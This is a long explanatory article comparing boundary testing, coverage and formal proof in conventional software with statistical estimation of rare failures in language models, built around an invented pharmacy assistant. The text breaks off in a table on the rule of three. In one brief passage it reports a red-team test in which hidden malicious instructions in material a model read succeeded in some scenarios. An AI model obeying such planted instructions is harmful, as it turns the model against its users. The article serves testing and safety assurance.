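# Limiting rare failures in learned models, compared with conventional software

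## How conventional software handles edge cases, and what a learned model is

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data. Chatbots, speech recognisers and the vision systems of self-driving cars are learned models. Most of them work well on most inputs, but they may still give a wrong answer once in ten thousand uses, or once in ten million. Software engineers have dealt with rare errors for decades and have good methods for them, but those methods were designed for programs made of written rules. Limiting rare failures in a learned model requires keeping the methods that still work and replacing the rest, largely with statistics and with checks placed around the model.

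In this field, a failure is an output or action that meets a written definition of unacceptable behaviour. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the failure happens, where a use can be a request, an hour, a mile or a task.

### A rule and its tests

An edge case is an input at or near the limit of what a program must handle. For example, a pharmacy's ordering program might have to accept single doses of an invented medicine up to and including 400 milligrams, the limit on its label, and reject any larger dose. The programmer starts from this requirement and writes code that is barely longer than the requirement itself.

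```
MAX_DOSE_MG = 400

def check_dose(dose_mg):
    if dose_mg > MAX_DOSE_MG:
        return "reject"
    return "accept"
```

The line beginning with `if` creates a branch, a point where the program does one of two things depending on a condition. Testers can't try every possible dose, but a rule like this makes that unnecessary. The requirement splits all doses into two groups, and the program should treat every dose in a group the same way, so one dose can represent the rest of its group. Testers call these groups equivalence partitions. They still need to check the border between the groups, because programmers make mistakes there, such as typing `>=` instead of `>` or setting the limit one step too high.

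Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, a guide to the syllabus of an international certification body for software testers, describe the standard remedy. The tester tries the boundary value and its nearest neighbours. For the dose rule, in whole milligrams, that means 399, 400 and 401. Each wrong operator then gives itself away:

| Condition in the code | 399 mg | 400 mg | 401 mg | Tests that fail |
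|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dose > 400` (correct) | accept | accept | reject | none |
| `dose >= 400` | accept | reject | reject | 400 |
| `dose == 400` | accept | reject | accept | 400, 401 |
| `dose < 400` | reject | accept | accept | 399, 401 |
| `dose <= 400` | reject | reject | accept | all |
| `dose != 400` | reject | accept | reject | 399 |

A simpler version of the method tests only the two values on either side of the border, 400 and 401. It would miss the last mistake in the table, a program that accepts exactly 400 mg and nothing else. Hamburg and Roman work through a similar case, a login name of at least six characters, and find that the two-value version exposes 8 of 10 wrong conditions. Adding one more value on each side exposes the other two. *DSpec2Test* (2026) presents a tool that generates such tests automatically. It derives the partitions from a formal specification and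 produces tests that set one variable at a time to an edge of its range while leaving the others free.

Some bugs survive all this. Suppose a customer orders "0.5 g" and the program, which ignores the unit, compares 0.5 with 400 and accepts the order. The programmer writes a test containing that order, confirms that it fails, fixes the code, and runs the test again before every later release. This is called a regression test. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not count a reported bug as fixed until they have added a test that would have exposed it. They now maintain about 590 times as much test code as program code. The practice is worthwhile because fixes last, since the same order will take the same path through the program next time. That assumption holds only partly for a learned model.

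Conventional software can also handle situations that the main rule does not cover. If the dose field contains the words "four hundred", the comparison makes no sense, and the program can raise an exception, which means it leaves the normal path and jumps to code written for that kind of problem. SQLite's developers test such code by simulating failures. They make the program's first request for memory fail, check that the program handles the failure correctly, then make the second request fail, and so on until an operation finishes without reaching a simulated failure.

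An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition the programmer believes must always be true at that point, such as "the dose is greater than zero", and stops the program if it is false. SQLite's core contains 6,754 assertions. The developers switch them off in the released version because they make the engine run about three times slower.

### Coverage and proof

Passing tests provide no evidence about code they never ran. Engineers therefore measure coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests exercise, and some measures are stricter than others. With a second condition, the dose rule might reject an order if the dose exceeds 400 mg or the patient is under 12. Two tests, 500 mg and 300 mg for an adult, run every line and produce both outcomes, but both would still pass if the programmer had left out the age condition. A third test, 300 mg for a child of eight, would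 catch that omission. Together, the three tests satisfy what aviation engineers call modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself.

How thoroughly an aircraft maker must test its software depends on what could go wrong. Engineers rate the severity of losing each function and assign it an assurance level from E, the lowest, to A (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the coverage requirements under DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. Tests had to run every statement in software at levels A to C, and take every decision both ways at levels A and B. Only level A also required MC/DC.

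Testing every combination of conditions would be safer still, but it takes too long for large decisions. Some decisions in real avionics code have 36 conditions or more. Thirty-six conditions have 2³⁶ combinations, about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years to test at a hundred tests a second. MC/DC requires as few as 37 tests for a decision of that size.

Coverage is easy to overrate. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that it is a measure, not a kind of test, and that tests must come from the requirements. Tests written by looking at the code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. SQLite's developers had concentrated on full MC/DC for much of the project's life, but from 2014 a new generation of fuzzers (tools that run a program on many mutated inputs) found crashes and even a few wrong results.

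Formal proof goes further than any set of tests because it covers every input. For the original dose rule, it would show that for every whole number *d*, `check_dose(d)` returns "reject" exactly when *d* is greater than 400. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the requirements and limits of such proofs. The method must be sound, meaning that any property it proves holds when the program runs, and someone must state the desired property in precise logical terms. It is mathematically impossible for a tool to decide correctness for every program, so some tools need human help, some handle only certain programs, and some raise false alarms about correct code.

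Within those limits, proof works on an industrial scale. Urban and Miné report that avionics engineers use an analyser called Astrée to check programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, such as invalid memory access. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recognises a formal-methods supplement to the current standard, DO-178C, as one acceptable, but not mandatory, route to approval. However, no proof can establish that 400 was the right number to copy from the label.

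### How a language model produces an answer

Delseny and colleagues name two differences between learned and classical software. Data, rather than instructions, determine how a learned component behaves. Learned components are also fundamentally stochastic (chance plays a part in them), while classical programs are essentially deterministic.

The first difference comes from training. The developer chooses a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them until the function's outputs closely match a set of examples. For a language model, the examples are text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the procedure: the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training program compares this prediction with the actual next token. The penalty is the negative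 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty. Small adjustments that lower the penalty, repeated over an enormous amount of text, produce a model that can answer questions about medicines. Its parameters can number in the hundreds of billions, and none of them is an explicit rule such as `if dose_mg > 400`.

Chance enters when the model answers. It computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

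*p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Raising a setting called the temperature, *T*, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Suppose the answer so far reads "The most you should take at once is", and at a temperature of 1 the token "800" has one hundred-thousandth of the probability of "400". The wrong number then comes up about once in 100,000 draws. Changing the temperature to *T* raises that ratio to the power 1/*T*, so the odds fall to one in ten billion at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to about one in 300 at a temperature of 2.

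Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one unlikely token can change the rest of the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on models that write code, notes that the same prompt sent twice may produce programs that differ only in a variable's name or that use entirely different algorithms.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, is at best a partial fix. If the most likely token for some request is the wrong dose, the model will give the wrong dose every time.

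Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He and colleagues, reports giving a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was processing in the same batch. With specially written calculation routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic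 versions.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found the same effect in two older, smaller models. At temperature zero, outputs were distinct in about 24 percent of repeated runs for one model and 9 percent for the other. At temperature 0.7, almost every run differed. Most such variation is harmless, as when one run says Queens and another says New York City, but it means that one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

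Developers often cannot control the temperature. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page from the Nette web framework project, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a temperature setting with an error, and Gemini silently ignores it.

### One failure in 100,000

The pharmacy assistant and its figures are invented. It is a language model that answers customers' questions about medicines and receives one million requests a day. The failure that matters is stating a dose above the labelled maximum, which happens in 1 out of 100,000 requests without safeguards. The pharmacy will tolerate one such failure a year.

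By everyday standards the assistant is already superb. A pharmacist who answered 100 questions a day, 250 days a year, and slipped as seldom as this would overstate a dose once in four years. But the assistant answers as many questions each day as 10,000 such pharmacists:

- 1,000,000 requests × 1/100,000 = 10 failures a day, or 3,650 a year.
- One failure a year means 1 in 365,000,000 requests, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

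The failure rate has to fall by a factor of 3,650. Even at the starting rate, a tester who reads a thousand answers will most likely see nothing wrong.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. Even at a million queries a day, they note, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query would produce about one a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent, and some days would have two or three.

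### Unusual inputs and unlucky draws

Angell and colleagues distinguish the distribution of inputs a model receives from the distribution of outputs it generates for any one input. A failure can be rare because the request that triggers it is rare, or because the model only occasionally produces a bad output for an ordinary request.

Three different patterns of error could each produce about ten failures a day among the million requests. In the first, ten customers a day ask about doses in grains, an old apothecaries' unit, and the assistant gets the conversion wrong every time but answers everyone else correctly. In the second, no request is special, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing a bad answer. In the third, which mixes the first two, 10,000 customers a day phrase their question in a slightly confusing way, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a bad answer.

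The per-request failure probability, *p(x)*, is the chance that one fixed request *x* produces the failure when the software draws the answer at random. Write *w(x)* for the share of that request in the operating conditions, the mix of inputs and circumstances that the system meets in real use. Then

*failure rate = Σₓ w(x) · p(x)*

In the grains case *w* is tiny and *p* is 1. In the second case *p* is tiny everywhere.

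An engineer investigating a complaint can reproduce the failure on the question about grains by resending it, much as she could with a conventional bug. The hard part was thinking of grains. If the failure came from an unlucky draw, resending the customer's exact words will produce a correct answer 99,999 times in 100,000. Conventional programs also have some intermittent failures, caused by faulty hardware or unlucky timing, but `check_dose(401)` does not occasionally return "accept".

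Angell and colleagues observe that safety evaluators typically collect or invent many prompts for a language model but sample only one or a few answers to each, which can give a false sense of security about every prompt on the list. Sampling thousands of answers to a few prompts would instead miss failures on other prompts. In their measurements, harmless-looking rewrites of the same query changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A customer who asks "how much can I take?" may therefore face a very different risk from one who asks "what's the most I can have?"

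## Why written rules and tests do not carry over

Three tests were enough for `check_dose` because the programmer had a requirement to work from, the code branched exactly at the requirement's boundary, and the computer will handle 401 mg the same way next year as it does today. Testers have much less to rely on with the pharmacy assistant. They should still send it questions and read the answers, but a passed test supports a weaker conclusion.

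### Incomplete specifications

The requirement for the dose rule fits in one sentence, but nobody can write such a sentence for many of the tasks that people give to learned models. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of a car that must recognise pedestrians. An engineer can easily require this but can't easily define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. People seem to need examples as well as rules to define such categories, and Salay and colleagues think machine learning may be the only way to build software that recognises them.

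The examples then become a poor substitute for the specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a specification covers every case that falls under it, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is always incomplete. Suppose a developer trains a tiny model to replace `check_dose`, whose limit is 400 mg, and the nearest examples on either side are 390 mg, labelled "accept", and 410 mg, labelled "reject". A model that switches at 392 mg and one that switches at 408 mg both fit the data perfectly, and nothing in the data favours 400 mg. More examples would narrow the gap, but safety-critical cases are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them.

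Testing suffers too, because every test needs an expected answer. Testers call the source of that answer an oracle. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, describe two ways of working without one:

- **Pseudo-oracles.** The tester runs several systems built for the same task on the same input and investigates any disagreement. The systems may share a mistake, however. Three assistants trained on the same outdated leaflet would agree on the same wrong dose.
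- **Metamorphic testing.** The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If a customer asks for the maximum in grams instead of milligrams, the number should be a thousand times smaller. An assistant that answers "800 mg" and "0.8 g" passes this test and is wrong both times.

The pharmacy is better off than the car maker because the label states a maximum dose. But whether "take two, and two more if the pain comes back" exceeds that maximum depends on the strength of the tablets and the time between doses.

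### Coverage without branches

A learned model runs on ordinary code, so an engineer can measure its code coverage, but the result is useless because the code does much the same multiplication and addition with the parameters whatever the input is. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input reached 100 percent code coverage for most of the systems tested.

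They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron in a neural network is a small unit that combines the numbers it receives into one output and passes that on. It counts as covered once some test pushes its output above a chosen threshold *t*:

*neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)*

Single inputs that ran all the code activated less than 10 percent of the neurons. Pei and colleagues then built a tool that alters inputs to activate more neurons while also making several models trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 models, and its inputs achieved 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. This showed that a guided search finds errors, but not whether trying to increase neuron coverage helped find them.

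There is a reason for doubt. Testers of conventional software rely on coverage because they assume that inputs which run the same piece of code will all fail or all pass, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. Neurons give no such assurance. Suppose the tiny dose model has a single neuron, which outputs

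*max(0, dose − 408)*

and the model rejects the order whenever that output is above zero. One test at 500 mg activates the neuron, so coverage is 100 percent, and the test passes. The model still accepts every dose from 401 to 408 mg. Branch coverage would also miss a wrong constant in ordinary code, but there the tester knows to try 400 and 401, because the requirement says where the border is. In a model with thousands of input numbers, nobody knows where the borders run.

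Several groups have since tested the measures, mostly on image classifiers, with discouraging results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared neuron coverage with a standard score for robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. The correlation was weak and negative, between −0.16 and −0.29. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes a small experiment with a measure modelled on MC/DC, the strict aviation criterion. Under this measure, a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers is covered if a test has shown that one can flip the sign of the other by itself. A useful measure should correlate positively with the share of adversarial images (images altered on purpose to fool the model) in a test set, but across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, the correlation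 was −0.54.

Adversarial images rarely occur in practice, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues used natural images instead, with four datasets and five networks. They counted each group of similar mistakes as one fault, so that near-identical errors would not inflate the total. They found no correlation between coverage and faults. A measure of how varied the test images were correlated much more strongly with faults, and a tester can compute it without running the model under test.

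Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models, from BERT (2018) to a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They added noise to texts and compared the altered texts that caused errors with those that did not. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the others. The difference should have been far larger if coverage were sensitive to errors, which suggests that coverage mainly reflects whether a text is new. Coverage tracked variety fairly well, rising with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more error-causing inputs (4.56 percent more according to the abstract, 3.35 percent according to the introduction).

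These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures may not hold for a current assistant. The pharmacy probably couldn't repeat the experiment on its own assistant, because measuring neuron coverage requires seeing inside the model, which companies that sell access to models seldom allow. At present, coverage can help a tester notice that a test set lacks variety, but no coverage figure for a neural network can provide the assurance that full MC/DC provides in the approval of an aircraft.

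### Passed tests and their neighbours

A tester who runs `check_dose` at 300 mg also learns what it will do at 299. This inference can fail for a learned model. Pei and colleagues describe a self-driving system from Nvidia that correctly output a left turn for one photograph of a road, but output a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

Models that process text have the same problem. Marijan and Gotlieb cite an experiment in which researchers inserted misleading sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the models' score fell from 75 to 36 percent. Those were early systems, and the researchers had chosen the sentences to make them fail. But ordinary rewording can also affect a model's behavior, as Angell and colleagues showed with harmless-looking rewrites.

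Testing the neighbours as well is only a partial remedy, because there are too many. A twelve-word question with five acceptable choices for each word has 5¹², or about 244 million, versions, which is as many questions as the pharmacy assistant receives in eight months. Many of these versions would sound strange, but customers do sometimes write strange sentences.

Boundary testing also needs inputs that have an order, as whole numbers do, but no question comes next after "how much can I take?" A tester can sample rewordings and count how many cause failures. That is worth doing, but it is closer to an opinion poll than to a boundary test because it estimates a rate from a sample, so it needs sampling statistics.

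### The same question twice

Thinking Machines found that a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because the order in which it adds numbers varies with the batch size. Repeating the calculations on the same batch of requests gives the same results every time, so the unpredictable order in which the graphics chip's parallel cores finish is not the main cause, though it is the more common explanation.

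A sum rounded to three significant digits shows why the order matters:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding 4 again gives 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the sum is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time in batches. When a batch is large, each core of the chip can compute a long sum alone, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add up the partial results. This groups the numbers differently, which can change the result slightly. The small differences pass from layer to layer, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model picks. This also happens on servers without graphics chips.

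The remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, which made Thinking Machines' test run 61.5 percent slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent from building this method into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens in the usual fast way, verifies them, and rolls back where the check fails. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says the overhead then falls mainly on the requests that need repeatable answers, and calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem.

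That seems right for a single model on a single kind of machine. *DiFR* (2025) cautions that the guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the device all stay the same, and many services use several types of chip. Assistants that look things up also vary for other reasons. A seed, the starting number for a random number generator, can make the draws repeatable, but Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that it can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a request to another system from timing out. If the pharmacy assistant consults a label database that is slow one morning, the model receives different text and may give a different answer.

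Repeatability helps engineers investigate complaints. SGLang accepts a seed with each request, so an engineer who had stored the seed and the exact input could reproduce a bad sampled output instead of waiting for it to recur.

Fixing a model's random seed makes its answers repeatable, but it does not make them right. If a pharmacy's model handles 100,000 different questions, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing a wrong dose, fresh draws spread the errors across different customers. With one fixed seed, each question always gets the same answer, and on average one of the 100,000 will always get a wrong one. The expected failure rate is the same as before, but the pharmacy is worse off if that question is a popular one.

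### Corrections that spread, or do not spread enough

When the programmer fixed the bug with "0.5 g", she changed how the program handled units and could see which orders the change would affect. A developer who retrains the assistant to correct its answers about grains has no line of code to edit. Training adjusts parameters that also affect other answers, so the correction may unintentionally change what the assistant says about unrelated medicines.

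Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different model even from the same examples, and that a slight change in the examples can arbitrarily rearrange the model's internal structure. A safety assessor who has studied the old model therefore can't assume that the findings apply to the new one. Regression tests remain useful, but the developer has to run all of them after every change, and each result covers only one wording of the input and perhaps one sampled output.

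A correction can also be too narrow. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared errors found by coverage-driven tools with errors found by gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input to mislead the model. Retraining with the gradient-based methods did not fix the errors the coverage-driven tools had found. Similarly, the developer who teaches the assistant about grains may find that it still mishandles drams.

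### What the car industry did about it

The car industry faced these problems early because it already had detailed rules. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers harm caused by malfunctions. Engineers give each safety requirement a level from A (lowest risk) to D (highest risk), and the standard recommends techniques for each level.

In 2017, Salay and colleagues went through the software part of the first edition. It listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for single units of software and the rest for the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that a car maker would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups:

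| Verdict for a learned component | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies as it stands | Analysis of boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Applies as it stands | Fault injection | An engineer can break links in a network or change its parameters at random |
| Needs adapting | Walk-through of the code by colleagues | A reader can't follow a neural network line by line |
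| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has no variable names to reuse |

About 40 percent of the techniques fell into the last group. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, repeat the figure as a share of "software safety methods", which is broader than what Salay and colleagues counted. The 40 percent also includes some techniques, such as the rule on variable names, that exist to help people read code, and a neural network loses little by breaking them. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, so that engineers could find another way to achieve it.

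The 2018 follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative about causes. They scored how much of the standard's verification (checking a design or program against its specification) and testing would survive if one ingredient were missing. A recommended method counted once and a highly recommended one twice:

*score = (total weight of methods that still apply) / (total weight of all methods)*

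Averaged over the four risk levels, the results were:

| Situation | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot understand the model | 26% | 97% |

The second row roughly describes the pharmacy assistant, but only for maximum doses. Nobody can read its parameters, but the label gives the right answer, so nearly all the testing methods can still be applied. They are somewhat less effective for the reasons above, which the score doesn't reflect because it covers only whether a method can be applied. A pedestrian detector has neither readable parameters nor a reference that gives the right answer.

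The 2018 second edition of ISO 26262 is still the baseline for production cars, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). In December 2024 ISO added a companion document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which divides the risks into two categories. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448, a standard about hazards in systems that work as designed, to cover cases where nothing has broken but the model is not good enough. A camera system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow belongs in the second category.

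In place of the missing techniques, the ISO document requires the developer to build an assurance argument for the particular project, a documented case that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Its introduction says that the range of applications and the pace of change make detailed requirements impossible. The document has chapters on the life cycle of datasets, collecting data from cars in use, and approving a model again after retraining, which would make little sense for a program like `check_dose`.

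Existing safety standards still apply to the conventional parts of a system that uses AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, explains that ISO 26262 still covers a component that prepares data for the model without using AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a more general technical report, sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for technologies in the report's Class I.

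*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) summarises the change as a shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time.

Aviation has been cautious as well. Mohseni and colleagues mention a European Union Aviation Safety Agency report on design assurance for neural networks. Delseny and colleagues, whose group included engineers from Airbus, Thales and the French railways, restricted their analysis to models that finish learning before they enter service. Such models do not change in flight, but they still pose problems of specification, robustness and verification, which the group lists among its main challenges.

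### How much of this is new?

Some engineers may find this contrast overdrawn, because large conventional systems also have rare, unpredictable failures that no test anticipated, such as bugs that appear only when two processes collide. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that programmed software has an error rate too. ISO 26262 never required anyone to measure that rate directly, and relied on careful development to keep it low. Marijan and Gotlieb trace the discussion of "non-testable" programs, which lack a test oracle, back to 1982. A learned component also fails in a familiar way, by giving a wrong output for some input, so Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing methods for analysing the consequences of a failure still apply.

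The objection is right about a good deal. Random variation in a model's answers partly results from operators' choice to favor speed, and the statistical methods in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* work largely the same way for learned and conventional components, though learned ones need some extra care. The objection is weaker on diagnosis and repair. After her month of work, the engineer can usually point to the lines that caused the collision, explain why, and show that the new version rules it out. Nobody can yet do this routinely for a model with billions of parameters. A developer can show that a failure has become rarer, which is useful but does not rule the failure out.

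### Rules around the model

Written rules and tests still work as well as ever for the ordinary code around a model. Salay and colleagues recommend conventional programming for any function that engineers can specify completely, and partial rules for the rest. For example, no one can fully define a pedestrian, but a car maker can set a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall and discard detections that break it. Salay and colleagues also mention a "safety envelope", which limits the model to actions already known to be safe.

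The maximum dose of a medicine is exactly the sort of thing that engineers can specify. The pharmacy could therefore have the model return a medicine and a number in separate fields, and let ordinary code decide what happens next:

```
def reply(medicine, dose_mg):
    if medicine not in LABEL_MAX_MG:
        return "Please ask a pharmacist."
    if dose_mg <= 0 or dose_mg > LABEL_MAX_MG[medicine]:
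        return "Please ask a pharmacist."
    return f"The most you can take at once is {dose_mg} mg."
```

Doses of 399, 400 and 401 mg test this rule as well as they tested the original, regardless of how the model produced its number. The last line matters as much as the comparison, because if the model wrote the sentence itself, it could put 400 in the field and 800 in the text.

Such a rule checks only the values it receives. If a customer asks about one medicine and the model fills in the name of another with a higher limit, the code will approve a dangerous dose. The pharmacy can reduce that risk by taking the name from the customer's order instead of from the model. It can also check inputs before the model sees them, such as by sending every question containing the word "grains" to a pharmacist. This correction affects only those questions because it doesn't change the model's parameters.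 Questions that don't fit into fields, such as whether it is safe to take a second tablet after vomiting up the first, still need a free-form answer.

Permissions work on the same principle. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent with tools for looking up accounts and issuing refunds. The model produces only text, which conventional software must turn into actions. A programmer can write that software to cap the size of a refund or block a tool altogether. The pharmacy might let its assistant read the label database but give it no means of changing an order. Random sampling could still produce a request to double someone's prescription, but the software would reject it every time.

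## Defining the failure and counting it in tests

The pharmacy has so far defined a failure as the assistant stating a dose above the labelled maximum. A grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, would soon have trouble applying this definition. Suppose the label allows 400 mg at once and each tablet contains 300 mg. "Take two" is an overdose, although it doesn't mention milligrams. "Never take 800 mg" is good advice, although it mentions a dose above the maximum. "400 mg every hour" is within the single-dose limit but still dangerous.

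A more usable definition is longer:

> An answer fails if a customer who followed it would take more than the label's maximum single dose or maximum daily dose. Convert tablets and spoonfuls to milligrams. Ignore any dose that the answer mentions only to warn against it. If the answer recommends two different doses, judge the higher one.

Some tasks allow a definition of failure that needs no judgement. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked a model to complete one line of code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret. A parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, can detect such a test every time.

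The pharmacy should settle the wording before it runs tests, because the wording affects the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a measured harm rate depends on the prompts, sampling and scoring rule as well as the model. A stricter grader would find a higher rate in the same answers.

### From a tolerable number to a rate

Engineers usually state reliability per demand or per hour. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the examples of one failure in 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft controls. Like the reactor software, the pharmacy assistant acts on demand, so the request is a natural unit. The pharmacy's limit of one failure a year is about 2.7 per billion requests. If customers sent five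 requests in each conversation, the same limit would be one failure in 73 million conversations.

The unit matters most when a task has many steps. If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps gets through without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

*P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

An agent that takes 200 independent steps, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure, has about a 2 percent chance of failing at least once. To bring the whole task down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2 million per step. Multiplying the number of steps by the failure rate per step gives an estimate that is never too low, even if the steps are not independent, but it can be far too high if failures cluster in the same few tasks.

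In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use the formula in reverse. A control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. If it is allowed to fail on at most one flight in a billion, it can fail on at most about 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵.

The reported failure rate can also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model read. In 8.5 percent of scenarios, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt could be as low as 0.6 percent if every scenario was equally hard, or as high as 8.5 percent if attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the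 rest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs the system *n* times and sees no failure. The true rate could still be above zero, and the tester wants to know how far above. A system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the rate at which such luck would have only a 5 percent chance:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
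- for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system runs 2,000 times without failing, the lowest limit we can put on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood asks for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

In other words, the test must be long enough that a system failing at exactly the limit would fail three times on average. The pharmacy's limit is one failure a year, so its test must run through three years of traffic, about 1.1 billion requests, without a failure.

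The 5 percent is the chance that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck. The chance that this particular assistant is worse than the limit also depends on how plausible a bad assistant was before the test. Kaur gives an example in which a model's harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, with equal probability. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, lowers the chance of the worse rate only from 50 to 44 percent. If the two possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to 7 percent. A modest benchmark therefore provides good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

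### When a failure turns up

One failure in the 2,000 runs proves that the assistant can fail, which no number of clean runs could have ruled out. It also raises the upper limit. A system with failure rate *p* produces at most one failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting that to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*. The same calculation works for larger counts:

| Failures seen | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Limit after 2,000 runs | Traffic needed to support "one a year" |
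|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.15% | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.24% | 4.7 years |
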